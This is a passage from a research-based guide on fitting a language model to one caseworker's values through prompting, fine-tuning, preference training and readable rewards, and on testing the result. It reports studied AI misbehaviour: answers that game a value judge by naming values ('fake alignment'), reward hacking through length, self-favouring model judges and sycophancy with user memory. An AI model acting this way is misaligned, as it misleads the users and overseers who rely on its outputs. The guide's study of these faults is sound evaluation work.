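*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* compares training a model on examples with putting the same examples in its prompt. The examples came from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 prompts and answers that researchers built with a strong model's help. The tested models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, had no chat training. GPT-4 scored their answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a test in which every question has a follow-up.

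Adding examples to the prompt improved the first answers up to about 20 or 30 examples, after which scores levelled off. With Mistral, fine-tuning did about as well as prompting up to 50 examples, the most the prompt could hold, and kept improving beyond that. With Llama, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match it.

Fine-tuning was clearly better than prompting on the follow-up questions. Prompted models got worse at them as the number of examples grew, and eventually scored below models given no examples, probably because every example was a single exchange. Rewriting URIAL's three fixed examples as two-turn conversations raised Llama's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, though Mistral's only rose from 5.55 to 5.68. If the caseworker wants to discuss drafts with the model, a few of her examples should include a correction and the improved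 letter.

Llama did worse with mismatched examples than with none. It scored 7.81 with six well-chosen examples and 6.25 without examples, but 2.13 when the researchers moved each answer to the next question. Showing the six answers without their questions gave 6.98. If the caseworker doubts one of the prompts that a model reconstructed for the 12 outbox letters, she would therefore do better to show that letter alone.

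Those results date from 2024, but later tests on other tasks show a similar pattern. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), accuracy rose from 42.4% with one example in the prompt to 85.1% with eight and 89.3% with 16, but going from 16 to 32 added less than half a percentage point. Methods that trained the weights were still improving at 32. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three examples in the prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000. As more examples were added to the prompt, performance improved at first and then declined, dropping sharply beyond 900, while performance with fine-tuning continued to improve.

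Putting all 300 of the caseworker's emails in one prompt is probably a bad idea, even though many current models could hold them. *Long Context, Less Focus* (2026) tested models on ambiguous requests that they could resolve only from background information in the prompt. Every model got worse as the prompt grew from about 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Large models declined gradually, while small ones failed early.

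A few well-chosen examples can work as well as many random ones. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026), 50 examples selected with BM25 for their similarity to the text being translated did as well as 250 random ones. The choice of model also mattered. In one comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash with five examples in its prompt beat a fine-tuned open model with 250.

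It is less clear whether a fine-tuned model should also have examples in its prompt. In the translation study, prompt examples helped even though they came from the same set as the training data. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tested reward models that adapted to each user's past choices, and found that also keeping those choices in the prompt had little effect on accuracy. Perhaps a similar sentence gives a translation model words it needs, whereas a general preference is already in the weights after training. If so, the caseworker's fine-tuned model would benefit more from a retrieved letter about housing deadlines than from another example of candour.

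### An instruction instead of examples

In *PICACO*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) search for a better-worded instruction instead of adding examples. They argue that a model asked to follow several values at once tends to neglect some of them, and that better wording can reduce this neglect.

PICACO starts with a simple instruction and 50 prompts. In each of ten rounds, the model answers the prompts, and a second model estimates how well each answer expresses each value. The program also measures how much an answer copies from the text that illustrates the values. Apart from some details, an answer's score is:

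$$\text{score}(y) = \beta \sum_k \log q(v_k \mid y) - \log q(s \mid y)$$

Here $q(v_k \mid y)$ is the estimate for value $k$, $q(s \mid y)$ measures the copying, and $\beta$ sets how much the values count. PICACO keeps the ten best answers to each prompt. It then tries new instructions and picks the one that makes the model most likely to write similar answers.

The logarithms give balanced ratings a higher score than uneven ones with the same total. If $\beta$ is 1 and the copying is equal, an answer rated 0.9 for candour and 0.1 for comfort gets −2.41 from the values, while one rated 0.5 for both gets −1.39. This suits a user who wants every value to show. The caseworker wants one value to come first, so she would have to define the order itself as the value, such as "tells the client the bad news before offering comfort".

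Jiang and colleagues tested two sets of four values. The Confucian set was benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, and the liberal set was universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation. GPT-4o scored the answers out of 5:

| Method | GPT-3.5, Confucian | GPT-3.5, liberal | Llama 3.1 8B, Confucian | Llama 3.1 8B, liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 3.41 | 2.66 | 3.29 | 2.67 |
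| Plain instruction naming the values | 3.31 | 2.73 | 3.16 | 2.65 |
| URIAL, with human-made examples | 3.62 | 3.03 | 3.53 | 3.03 |
| URIAL variant, with examples by GPT-4o | 3.56 | 2.94 | 3.32 | 2.90 |
| PICACO | 3.79 | 3.14 | 3.47 | 2.99 |

PICACO came first on GPT-3.5, but URIAL's human-made examples beat it on Llama. The examples by GPT-4o did worse than the human-made ones in every column, which is some of the most direct evidence that a teacher's demonstrations are weaker on values. (The gaps are small, and these are the values of whole traditions.)

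Some answers scored highly by mentioning the values in general terms without addressing the question. Jiang and colleagues call this fake alignment, and they corrected for it by lowering the scores of irrelevant answers. The teacher's letter to Tom Cole had the same fault, since it included a statement of how honest it was going to be.

Newer models may also have less need for an optimized instruction, since a plain one worked much better with o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, than with the older models. PICACO would appeal to the caseworker mainly because it needs 50 complaints but no replies to them. However, it also needs a judge that can recognise her values, and she would have to test that judge on letters she has already sorted.

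### When a substitute stops being better

DITTO's ranking, as Shaikh and colleagues set it up, assumes that no model can beat the user's texts on average, however long it trains:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[r] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[r]$$

In this formula, $r$ is how good a letter is by the caseworker's standard. A teacher's or a stranger's letters may be better than the model's first drafts, but they lose that advantage once the model writes equally good letters.

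Let $s$ be the share of the teacher's letters that put the truth first, and $m$ the share of the model's drafts that do. A comparison teaches candour when the teacher's letter is candid and the draft isn't, which happens with probability $s(1-m)$. It teaches comfort in the opposite case, with probability $(1-s)m$. The difference is the net push towards candour:

$$s(1-m) - (1-s)m = s - m$$

The push is zero once the drafts are as candid as the teacher's letters, and then it reverses. If 90% of the teacher's letters are candid, the comparisons divide like this:

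| Drafts that are candid | Comparisons that teach candour | Comparisons that teach comfort | Wrong lessons, as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 76.5% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 9% | 9% | 50% |
| 97% | 2.7% | 9.7% | 78% |

In the last row, the model is more candid than the teacher, perhaps because it also trained on the caseworker's own letters. The comparisons pull it back towards 90%. If they used her own letters instead, $s$ would be 100%, and no comparison would train the model to be comforting.

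This calculation assumes the teacher's lapses are random and weights all comparisons equally. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the opposite order, so the late errors may do more harm than the table indicates. Comparisons between drafts also become wrong once the drafts start getting worse, because DITTO still ranks later drafts higher.

The errors from a single unfaithful example do more harm than the same number of random errors. With seven examples and ten drafts for each, the first batch gives 70 comparisons. If one of the seven is a comforting letter about an eviction, it is ranked above all ten of its drafts, including any candid ones. If ten errors were instead spread at random over the seven examples, each example would still be ranked above eight or nine of its ten drafts. The ten comparisons from the eviction letter all push the model in the same direction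 on the same kind of complaint, and the caseworker has no eviction letter of her own to offset them.

Having the model write more drafts doesn't help, because the bad letter is still preferred in one of every seven comparisons. With 20 drafts per example, that is 20 out of 140. In DITTO's usual schedule the model drafts four times, which brings the total to 40 out of 280. Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on people's own texts, so all of this is deduced from the method's assumption, not measured.

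The simplest remedy is to run fewer rounds. After each round, the caseworker could compare ten of the teacher's letters with ten new drafts, without knowing which are which. When she no longer clearly prefers the teacher's letters, the program should stop ranking them above the drafts.

She can also give substitutes less weight. Suppose two of the seven examples are hers and five are the teacher's. With equal weights, her letters account for 20 of the 70 comparisons, or 29%. If each comparison with a teacher's letter counts a fifth as much, the total weight falls to 30, and her letters account for two thirds of it. One bad letter from the teacher then accounts for 7% of the total instead of 14%.

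The ranking can also put real examples above substitutes. With $E$ for her letters, $S$ for the teacher's and $B_0$ for the model's first drafts, it becomes:

$$E \succeq S \succeq B_0$$

Each comparison needs two replies to the same complaint, so the teacher would also have to answer the complaints that the user's own letters answer. Ranking the user's letters above the teacher's would show the model what the teacher gets wrong. The user has no letter about evictions, so the only comparison available there is $S \succeq B_0$. It ranks the teacher's letters above the first drafts, which are the drafts they are most likely to beat.

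Reading the letters helps more than any of these adjustments. If she corrects a teacher's letter until she would gladly send it, the assumption becomes reasonable again, except on points of law that she can't judge. The good and bad replies to Tom Cole are also safe to use as a pair, because she knows which one she prefers and that label stays correct however good the model gets.

### Rewards that a person can read

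After fine-tuning or preference training, whatever the model has inferred about the caseworker is in its weights, where she can't read it. With reward learning, researchers try to state the inference explicitly. They also call this inverse reinforcement learning, because it works backwards from behaviour to the goal behind it.

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, present a method called PARED, which describes every answer by eight features. A judge model scores helpfulness and harmlessness, five features measure topics, and the last is length. A simple classifier then learns to tell the demonstrations from the model's own answers, using only these features:

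$$D(z) = \sigma\left(w \cdot P(z) + b\right), \qquad \text{reward} = \log D(z)$$

The list $z$ holds an answer's features, $P(z)$ adds their squares and pairwise products to the list, and $w$ holds the weights. $D(z)$ is close to 1 when an answer looks like a demonstration. Training then increases the model's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and the classifier updates as the model's answers change. The reward can also be used to select answers without training the model. The highest-reward answer out of 16 beat a random one of the 16 in 58.2% of comparisons.

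Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations. It answered each prompt once for adults and once for children, so the results concern two audiences and not one person's values. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how often each trained version of Qwen2.5-3B beat the original:

| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | – | 46.9% |
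| PARED | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference pairs | – | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 65.5% | 85.8% |

Each preference pair ranked GPT-5.1's answer above one the model had written earlier. Training on the pairs alone didn't improve the model, but training on them after fine-tuning may have helped a little. This supports DITTO's practice of fine-tuning briefly before training on comparisons. PARED did best after fine-tuning, although its uncertainty range overlaps the pairs'.

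The result only partly held for a second model, Gemma 3 4B. Fine-tuning followed by PARED reached 61.8%, while fine-tuning followed by training on the raw helpfulness and harmlessness scores reached 75.9%. In that test, learning from the demonstrations how to combine the features worked less well than averaging the two scores.

PARED's readable features helped Wiliński and colleagues trace a training failure to the large positive weight their first classifier gave length. When they kept that classifier fixed, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the win rate was only 58.1%. By then, a demonstration outscored one of the model's answers only 7.6% of the time, so its answers usually received more reward than the examples they were supposed to resemble. Updating the classifier during training kept answers to about 648 tokens. Dropping length from the features worked almost as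 well, with a win rate of about 84% whether the classifier was fixed or not.

The caseworker could do the same with features of her own. Suppose a program compares the 50 eviction letters with her model's drafts and finds these weights:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| States the client's loss before any comfort | +2.3 |
| Says that Priya will ring | +1.9 |
| Gives a dated next step | +0.1 |
| Reveals another client's details | 0.0 |

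The first weight is what she hoped for, but the second is a mistake, caused by the teacher happening to end most of its letters by offering a call from the housing adviser. She can quickly set that weight to zero. A fine-tuned model could pick up the same pattern, and she would discover it only from drafts that sent every complainant to Priya.

She should check the small weights too, since they measure how the demonstrations differ from the drafts, not how much she cares about each feature. Neither the teacher nor the model reveals other clients' details, so that feature gets no weight, and with further training the model could start revealing them without losing any reward. She should give the feature a large negative weight by hand. The list of features has to cover what matters to her, because a feature that isn't on it can't get a weight. It also has to stay short, because PARED adds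 squares and products of the features, which turns eight features into 44 weights that are much harder to read.

Substitute examples can limit a learned reward as they limit DITTO. If the classifier uses only one feature, its ideal output is that feature's frequency among the demonstrations, divided by the sum of its frequencies among the demonstrations and the drafts. If 90% of the demonstrations and 15% of the drafts are candid, a candid letter gets 0.9/(0.9 + 0.15), or 0.86, and a comforting one gets 0.11. If 97% of the drafts become candid and the classifier learns to compare the demonstrations with only those new drafts, a candid letter gets 0.48 and a comforting one gets 0.77, so the comforting letter now gets the higher reward.

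PARED reduces this risk by leaving half the weight on the original data, so in this example the reward would still favour candour. If the weight on candour did turn negative, the caseworker could see it.

### Learning from flawed demonstrations

Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, train an agent to learn from a model's flawed demonstrations without copying its actions. They test this on control tasks in small grid worlds, not on text. In the main task, the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box in the next room. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote rules for the task, and the researchers replaced one or two of the skills with random moves to see how much this mattered.

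In one version, the agent learned from the moves in successful runs and then practised. It started well because it was copying the rules, but its score fell almost to zero between 500,000 and a million steps. With one skill damaged, its score had recovered to between 0.4 and 0.7 after two million steps (a perfect run scores about 1).

The other version learned from the rules which situations were promising. A network imitated the rules and played the game, and the researchers recorded how every run turned out, including the failures. From these records, a second network learned $V(o)$, the result to expect from situation $o$. The agent then started with this estimate for every action $a$:

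$$Q(o, a) = V(o)$$

$Q(o,a)$ is the agent's estimate of how well action $a$ will turn out. When the agent holds the key, its estimates are high, but at the start they don't favor any particular next action. With one skill damaged, the agent reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps in most cases. When the damaged skill was finding the box, the rules alone scored only about 0.2. The agent took much longer in this case but ended far above that score. An agent without advice stayed near zero throughout.

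This works because the game shows whether each run succeeded, so practice can correct what the rules got wrong. With letters, the caseworker has to read each one to judge whether it succeeded. Her closest equivalent would be to keep the teacher's 30 invented complaints but discard its replies, have her own model draft several answers to each complaint, and choose between them. The grid-world results suggest this idea but don't test it.

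### Matching the method to the examples

The caseworker should start by prompting a strong model, since this is the easiest method to undo: if a letter turns out to be bad, she can delete it from the prompt. She could include her description and about eight of her 38 letters, and add one of the teacher's letters only when the complaint is about an eviction. If the charity insists on a small model, she could fine-tune it on her 38 letters first, then add the teacher's letters at a lower weight after reading them carefully.

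| Examples available | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a description | A written instruction, which a search can improve | On broad sets of values, Jiang and colleagues beat fixed examples with one older model and lost to them with another |
| One to seven of the user's own | All of them in a strong model's prompt | On style, Cho and colleagues often beat DITTO this way with seven texts |
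| Four to seven of the user's own, with a small model | DITTO | On style, Shaikh and colleagues beat fine-tuning and prompting in the email study with four texts |
| Eight to 50, mostly the user's own | The closest few in the prompt, or fine-tuning if the model is small | On general answer quality, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* found that gains from prompting level off after 10 to 30 |
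| Eight to 50, mostly substitutes | In the prompt, or ranked below real examples with a low weight and few rounds | No direct test; the advice on ranking follows from DITTO's assumption |
| About 500 from a teacher | Fine-tuning, then a reward with readable features | For two audiences, Wiliński and colleagues reached 65.5%, against 57.9% for fine-tuning alone |
| Thousands from a teacher | Fine-tuning, then preference pairs or a readable reward | In the same study, these reached 82.0% and 85.8%, against 79.0% for fine-tuning alone |
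| Flawed demonstrations, with an automatic test of success | Learning which situations are promising, without copying actions | Kadkol and Wong tested this in grid worlds only |

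## Checking the result with the user

A model that has learned the wrong priority can still write letters that look right at a glance, like the warm reply to Dan Reid. To check for this fault, the caseworker can approve or edit a sample of the substitute examples, test the model on new letters, compare its drafts blind with those of a plainer system, and add cases in which two of her values conflict.

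### Saving real examples for the test

Retrieved or synthetic examples can partly replace real ones in training, but not in a test. Testing the model against the teacher's letters would only measure how well it imitates the teacher. The caseworker needs her own letters and decisions to find out whether the model does what she would do.

After the first few, real examples also add little to training. In the style tests by Shaikh and colleagues, the last four of an author's seven texts made little difference, but four texts can be very useful in a test. Suppose the model buries the bad news in half of the letters that contain any. Testing it on four held-out letters with bad news would reveal the problem at least once 94% of the time ($1 - 0.5^4$). If it buries the news in a quarter of them, the test would reveal it 68% of the time.

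How she divides the examples depends on how many she has. With only two letters, she can put the first in the prompt and test on the second, then swap them, and put both in the prompt once the test is over. With 12, she could follow Shaikh and colleagues, who trained on seven and split the rest between validation (for adjusting the settings) and the final test. She should use three of the six letters she has already held out from her outbox for validation, because a complaint no longer gives a fair test once she has rewritten the prompt to fix its draft.

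### Approving the substitutes

The user starts by reading the substitute demonstrations, along with anything a model has inferred about her. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had people check the claims a model made about users from their conversations. Over half of the doubtful claims were overgeneralisations, such as concluding that someone "is learning French" after one translation request. In a small trial, a program flagged unsupported claims and sent them back for revision, which raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

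Her approval is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because reading a suggestion can change what a person thinks. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while a model offered biased completions. Their views moved towards the model's, in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards, and most of them didn't notice. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale, which also occurred among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. The Transmitter reported that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation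 afterwards removed the shift.

Suggestions also influence which subjects people raise. *Reactive Writers* (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote essays with an assistant that was either positive or critical. The positive assistant often suggested global connectivity, while the critical one often suggested addiction, bullying and loneliness. Much of this slant carried over into the finished essays.

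A complete answer, such as one of the teacher's letters, may influence people more than a starting point does. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote with and without an AI suggestion. Their writing moved closer to the suggestion mainly when it was a complete answer, and less when it was only a starting point.

None of these studies asked people to approve examples for a model, and the caseworker may be harder to sway about her own job than a stranger is about the death penalty. But she can easily take a precaution by reading the facts of each case before she opens the letter and writing a line saying what she would do, such as "tell him about the payment first, then the visit". She could also have someone change the details in five of her rejected letters and mix them into the teacher's 50. If she approves three of the five, she is reading too generously and should start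 again another day.

### Testing on held-out letters

Next, the model gets the complaint and the facts behind each held-out letter. Before the model drafts anything, a program checks that no copy of the letter is in the prompt, the search index or the training data.

She then compares each draft with the letter she sent, checking whether it discloses the same facts in the same order and adds no promise she didn't make. The wording matters less. Suppose five of the six drafts put the bad news where she put it. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the model handles letters about housing, because none of the six was on that subject.

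She can add to the test by answering one new complaint a week without the model's help. These letters are especially useful because they didn't exist when she built the system, so they can't have influenced it.

### Blind comparisons with a plain baseline

The baseline should be the simplest thing she would otherwise use, such as the same model given her written description and no examples. If she doesn't prefer the fitted model's drafts to the baseline's, she can do without the examples.

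This check needs complaints but no letters from her, so she can use old complaints that she answered badly. For each complaint, a program gets one draft from each system, removes the labels and shuffles the order. She should compare only one pair per complaint, because drafts about the same case tend to share the same faults.

Suppose she prefers the fitted model in 14 of 20 comparisons, or 70%. A fair coin lands heads 14 or more times in 20 about 6% of the time. The Wilson interval shows which true win rates are consistent with a result like hers:

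$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed win rate, $n$ is the number of comparisons, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 0.7$ and $n = 20$, this becomes $(0.796 \pm 0.223)/1.192$, or about 48% to 85%. The interval includes 50%, so we can't rule out chance. We could have with 15 wins in 20, or with 21 in 30, which is also a 70% win rate but has an interval of 52% to 83%.

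She can't count on getting exactly 21 wins in 30, however. Even if she would prefer the fitted model 70% of the time in the long run, 30 comparisons would exclude chance only about 59% of the time. The table shows how many she needs for a chance of roughly 80% or better:

| How often she would prefer the fitted model in the long run | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 20 |
| 70% | About 50 |
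| 60% | About 200 |

Fifty comparisons take her about 50 minutes, at half a minute per letter. Two hundred take over three hours, and she may reasonably decide that such a small improvement isn't worth measuring. She should choose the number in advance, because stopping as soon as the interval is entirely above 50% makes a lucky streak look like a real difference.

For the same reason, the email study by Shaikh and colleagues had enough comparisons to show that DITTO did best overall, but not that it was best for a particular participant. Each of the 16 participants made 20 blind comparisons among five methods, so each method appeared in only eight comparisons per person, or 128 in total.

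### Cases where two values conflict

An ordinary complaint may not require a choice between candour and comfort, so she should add some complaints that do. In others, candour could conflict with a different value. For example, the full explanation might reveal another client's illness, or the client might have asked not to get bad news by letter. She writes down her own decision for each case before seeing the draft.

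Changing one fact in a case is a good way to test whether a model has learned a value or only a phrase. In Tom Cole's case, the charity sent his papers to the court six days late. The user can change the file so that the papers arrived on time and the judge made the order anyway. A model that has learned candour will tell Tom about the order without admitting a mistake, while one that has learned only the phrase "That was our mistake" may admit one the charity didn't make.

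### Using a model as the judge

Reading drafts after every change takes time, so developers often have another model judge them. These judges tend to favour text that reads as if a model wrote it. Shaikh and colleagues noticed that the Turbo versions of GPT-4 were more biased towards their own outputs, so they used an older version instead.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar bias in judgements of personalisation. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote both personalised and generic replies, and three people compared them. The people rated 54.6% of the personalised replies as no better than the generic ones. Every model judge gave higher ratings than the people, and the best judge's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.37 with theirs. The people's ratings also correlated weakly with each other, at about 0.33 on average. Models that often mentioned a user's traits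 in their own replies, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning", also gave more credit for such mentions when judging.

The three raters weren't the users whose traits the models had used. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, 21 researchers judged the profiles, suggested actions and reports that a research assistant had made for them. Four model judges then tried to predict which outputs each researcher had liked. There were two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always guessing "liked" would have been right two thirds of the time. No judge did significantly better than that, even with examples and definitions in its prompt.

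Two other tests also found that model judges miss a lot. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared model judges with 47 listeners. The judges caught 66% of the episodes that clearly didn't suit the listener, but they rated 17% of all the episodes suitable when the listener disagreed. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), people spotted 94.4% of the replies that made too little use of the information the model had about the user, while the best model judge spotted 63.9%.

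Judges do much better with a written standard and a clear difference between the answers. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a judge and human raters applied the same personal criteria to 2,830 pairs and agreed on 97.5% of them. But these were easy pairs, since people gave the better answers an average of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12. The high agreement that Li and colleagues reported also came from raters who had a written profile to go by. Judges seem to be fairly good at applying a stated preference and poor at guessing an unstated one. (Most of these tests concern usefulness and taste, so judges could do better or worse on moral priorities.)

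The caseworker should therefore ask the judge a narrow question, such as whether the letter states the client's loss before offering comfort, and check its answers on letters she has already sorted. Suppose the judge passes 19 of 20 candid letters, but also 6 of 20 comforting ones. If one model writes candid letters 90% of the time and another 50%, the judge will pass about 89% and 63% of their letters, so the measured gap will be about 26 points instead of 40.

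When the teacher is also the judge, its errors are harder to find. If the teacher counts "paperwork can easily cross in the post" as an honest explanation, it will write such sentences, approve them when it filters the letters, and approve them again when it tests the student. Using a judge from a different model family helps, though models trained on similar text may make the same error. Real people may still give lower ratings than a model judge, as they did with FSPO.

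### Value classifiers

A value classifier is a model that labels which values a text expresses. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2025) used one to test whether a prompt could steer a model towards each of ten broad values, such as benevolence, security and tradition. The classifier labelled the end of each of 1,000 dialogues before and after the model added a reply.

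For each value, they counted the dialogues that gained it ($G$), kept it ($R$), lost it ($L$) or never had it ($N$), and combined the counts into a score:

$$S = G + R - L - 0.5N$$

With a plain prompt, the counts for benevolence were 261, 318, 55 and 366, so $S$ was 341. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best, this is a score of 0.61. Asking for a reply in line with benevolence raised the score to 0.80. Across all ten values, naming the value in the prompt raised the average from 0.57 to 0.83.

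The method needs few resources and is easy to repeat, but the classifier was often wrong, with an F1 score of 0.66 on a standard test set. The experiment used only one model, an older one, and replies that opposed a value received the same score as neutral replies. A letter that misled Tom Cole, for example, would score no lower than a letter about opening hours.

A bigger problem for the caseworker is that the classifier detects whether a value is present, not which value takes priority. It might label both her candid letters and her comforting ones as benevolent. She would need a classifier that detects which value takes priority, and she could test it on the letters she has sorted.

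### Longer conversations

All of these checks cover a single reply, but she may revise a letter several times with the model. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to a model's values over a conversation. They steered an assistant towards one value while a second model, playing the user, pushed towards the same value or an opposing one for ten turns. The scenarios set self-direction against security, or universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power.

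They tested three assistants: Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Two steering methods used prompts, with or without reminders when the assistant drifted, and two changed the model's internal activations directly. To measure the result, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations instead of the text. At each turn $t$, it scored both values, and the researchers took the difference:

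$$A_t = z_t^{a} - z_t^{b}$$

A positive $A_t$ means that the assistant leans towards value $a$. Without steering, all three assistants favoured self-direction and universalism. When the assistant and user pushed in opposite directions, whichever side matched this original bias prevailed on average in 39 of 48 cases.

Scores also changed during the conversation, which the averages don't show. In one test, a prompt steered the assistant towards self-direction while the user pushed for security. Qwen's score was 2.10 on the first turn but between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on. The larger Llama fell from 1.13 to 0.40 over the ten turns, while the smaller one stayed between 0.55 and 0.83. Steering against the original bias could also fade even when the user pushed in the same direction as the prompt. With a prompt favouring power, the smaller Llama moved towards power for three or four turns,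 then drifted back and favoured universalism again by the seventh.

Changing the activations produced less drift but sometimes made the text incoherent. When one such method steered Qwen towards security and the user pushed in the same direction, a judge rated the text's coherence at 25 out of 100, compared with 83.5 without steering.

Models played both sides of these conversations, and Liscio and colleagues didn't check the probe against human judgement. They also didn't steer with demonstrations, so a model fine-tuned on the caseworker's letters might hold its position better. But if her model was originally biased towards comfort, she should expect that bias to return under pressure. To test this, she could play a nervous manager who keeps asking for a softer letter, and check whether the first, fifth and tenth versions still tell the client what went wrong.

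### Flattery

A model that knows a user well may also become too agreeable. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 students, then asked five models for personal advice with and without that background. A model judge measured how often the advice was overly agreeable. Adding a memory profile of the student raised that rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even when the added conversations were synthetic and unrelated to the student.

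*Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found that memory systems can increase this kind of flattery. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) used a model judge to measure affective alignment, which covers emotional validation and deference. All three studies concern stored information about the user, so we don't know whether demonstrations have the same effect.

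The caseworker could end up with a model that is candid with clients but flatters her. She can check by showing it the same evasive letter in two separate conversations, once as her own work and once as a colleague's. If it criticises only the colleague's, she shouldn't rely on its opinion of her drafts.

### From symptom to remedy

When a check fails, the kind of failure often suggests where to look first:

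| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts sound like her but leave the bad news until last | The examples show her voice but not her priority | Replace them with letters in which candour and comfort conflict |
| Drafts admit mistakes the charity didn't make | Nearly every example contains an admission | Add cases where somebody else was at fault, or nobody knows yet |
| Held-out results are good, but new complaints go badly | Copies of the held-out letters got into the examples, or the new complaints are of a different kind | Remove the copies, and test on letters she has written since |
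| The judge gives high scores, but she prefers the baseline | The judge shares the teacher's habits | Trust her own blind choices, and test another judge on her sorted letters |
| She approves almost everything, including letters she once rejected | The suggestions are influencing her | Write down her decision before reading each letter |
| Drafts become less candid in later rounds of training | The program still ranks the teacher's letters above drafts that are now better | Stop those comparisons and go back to an earlier version |
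| The first draft is candid but the fifth isn't | The model's original bias has returned | Start a new conversation with the facts and her instructions |
| The model praises her evasive drafts | Its information about her makes it too agreeable | Ask for criticism in a conversation without her profile |
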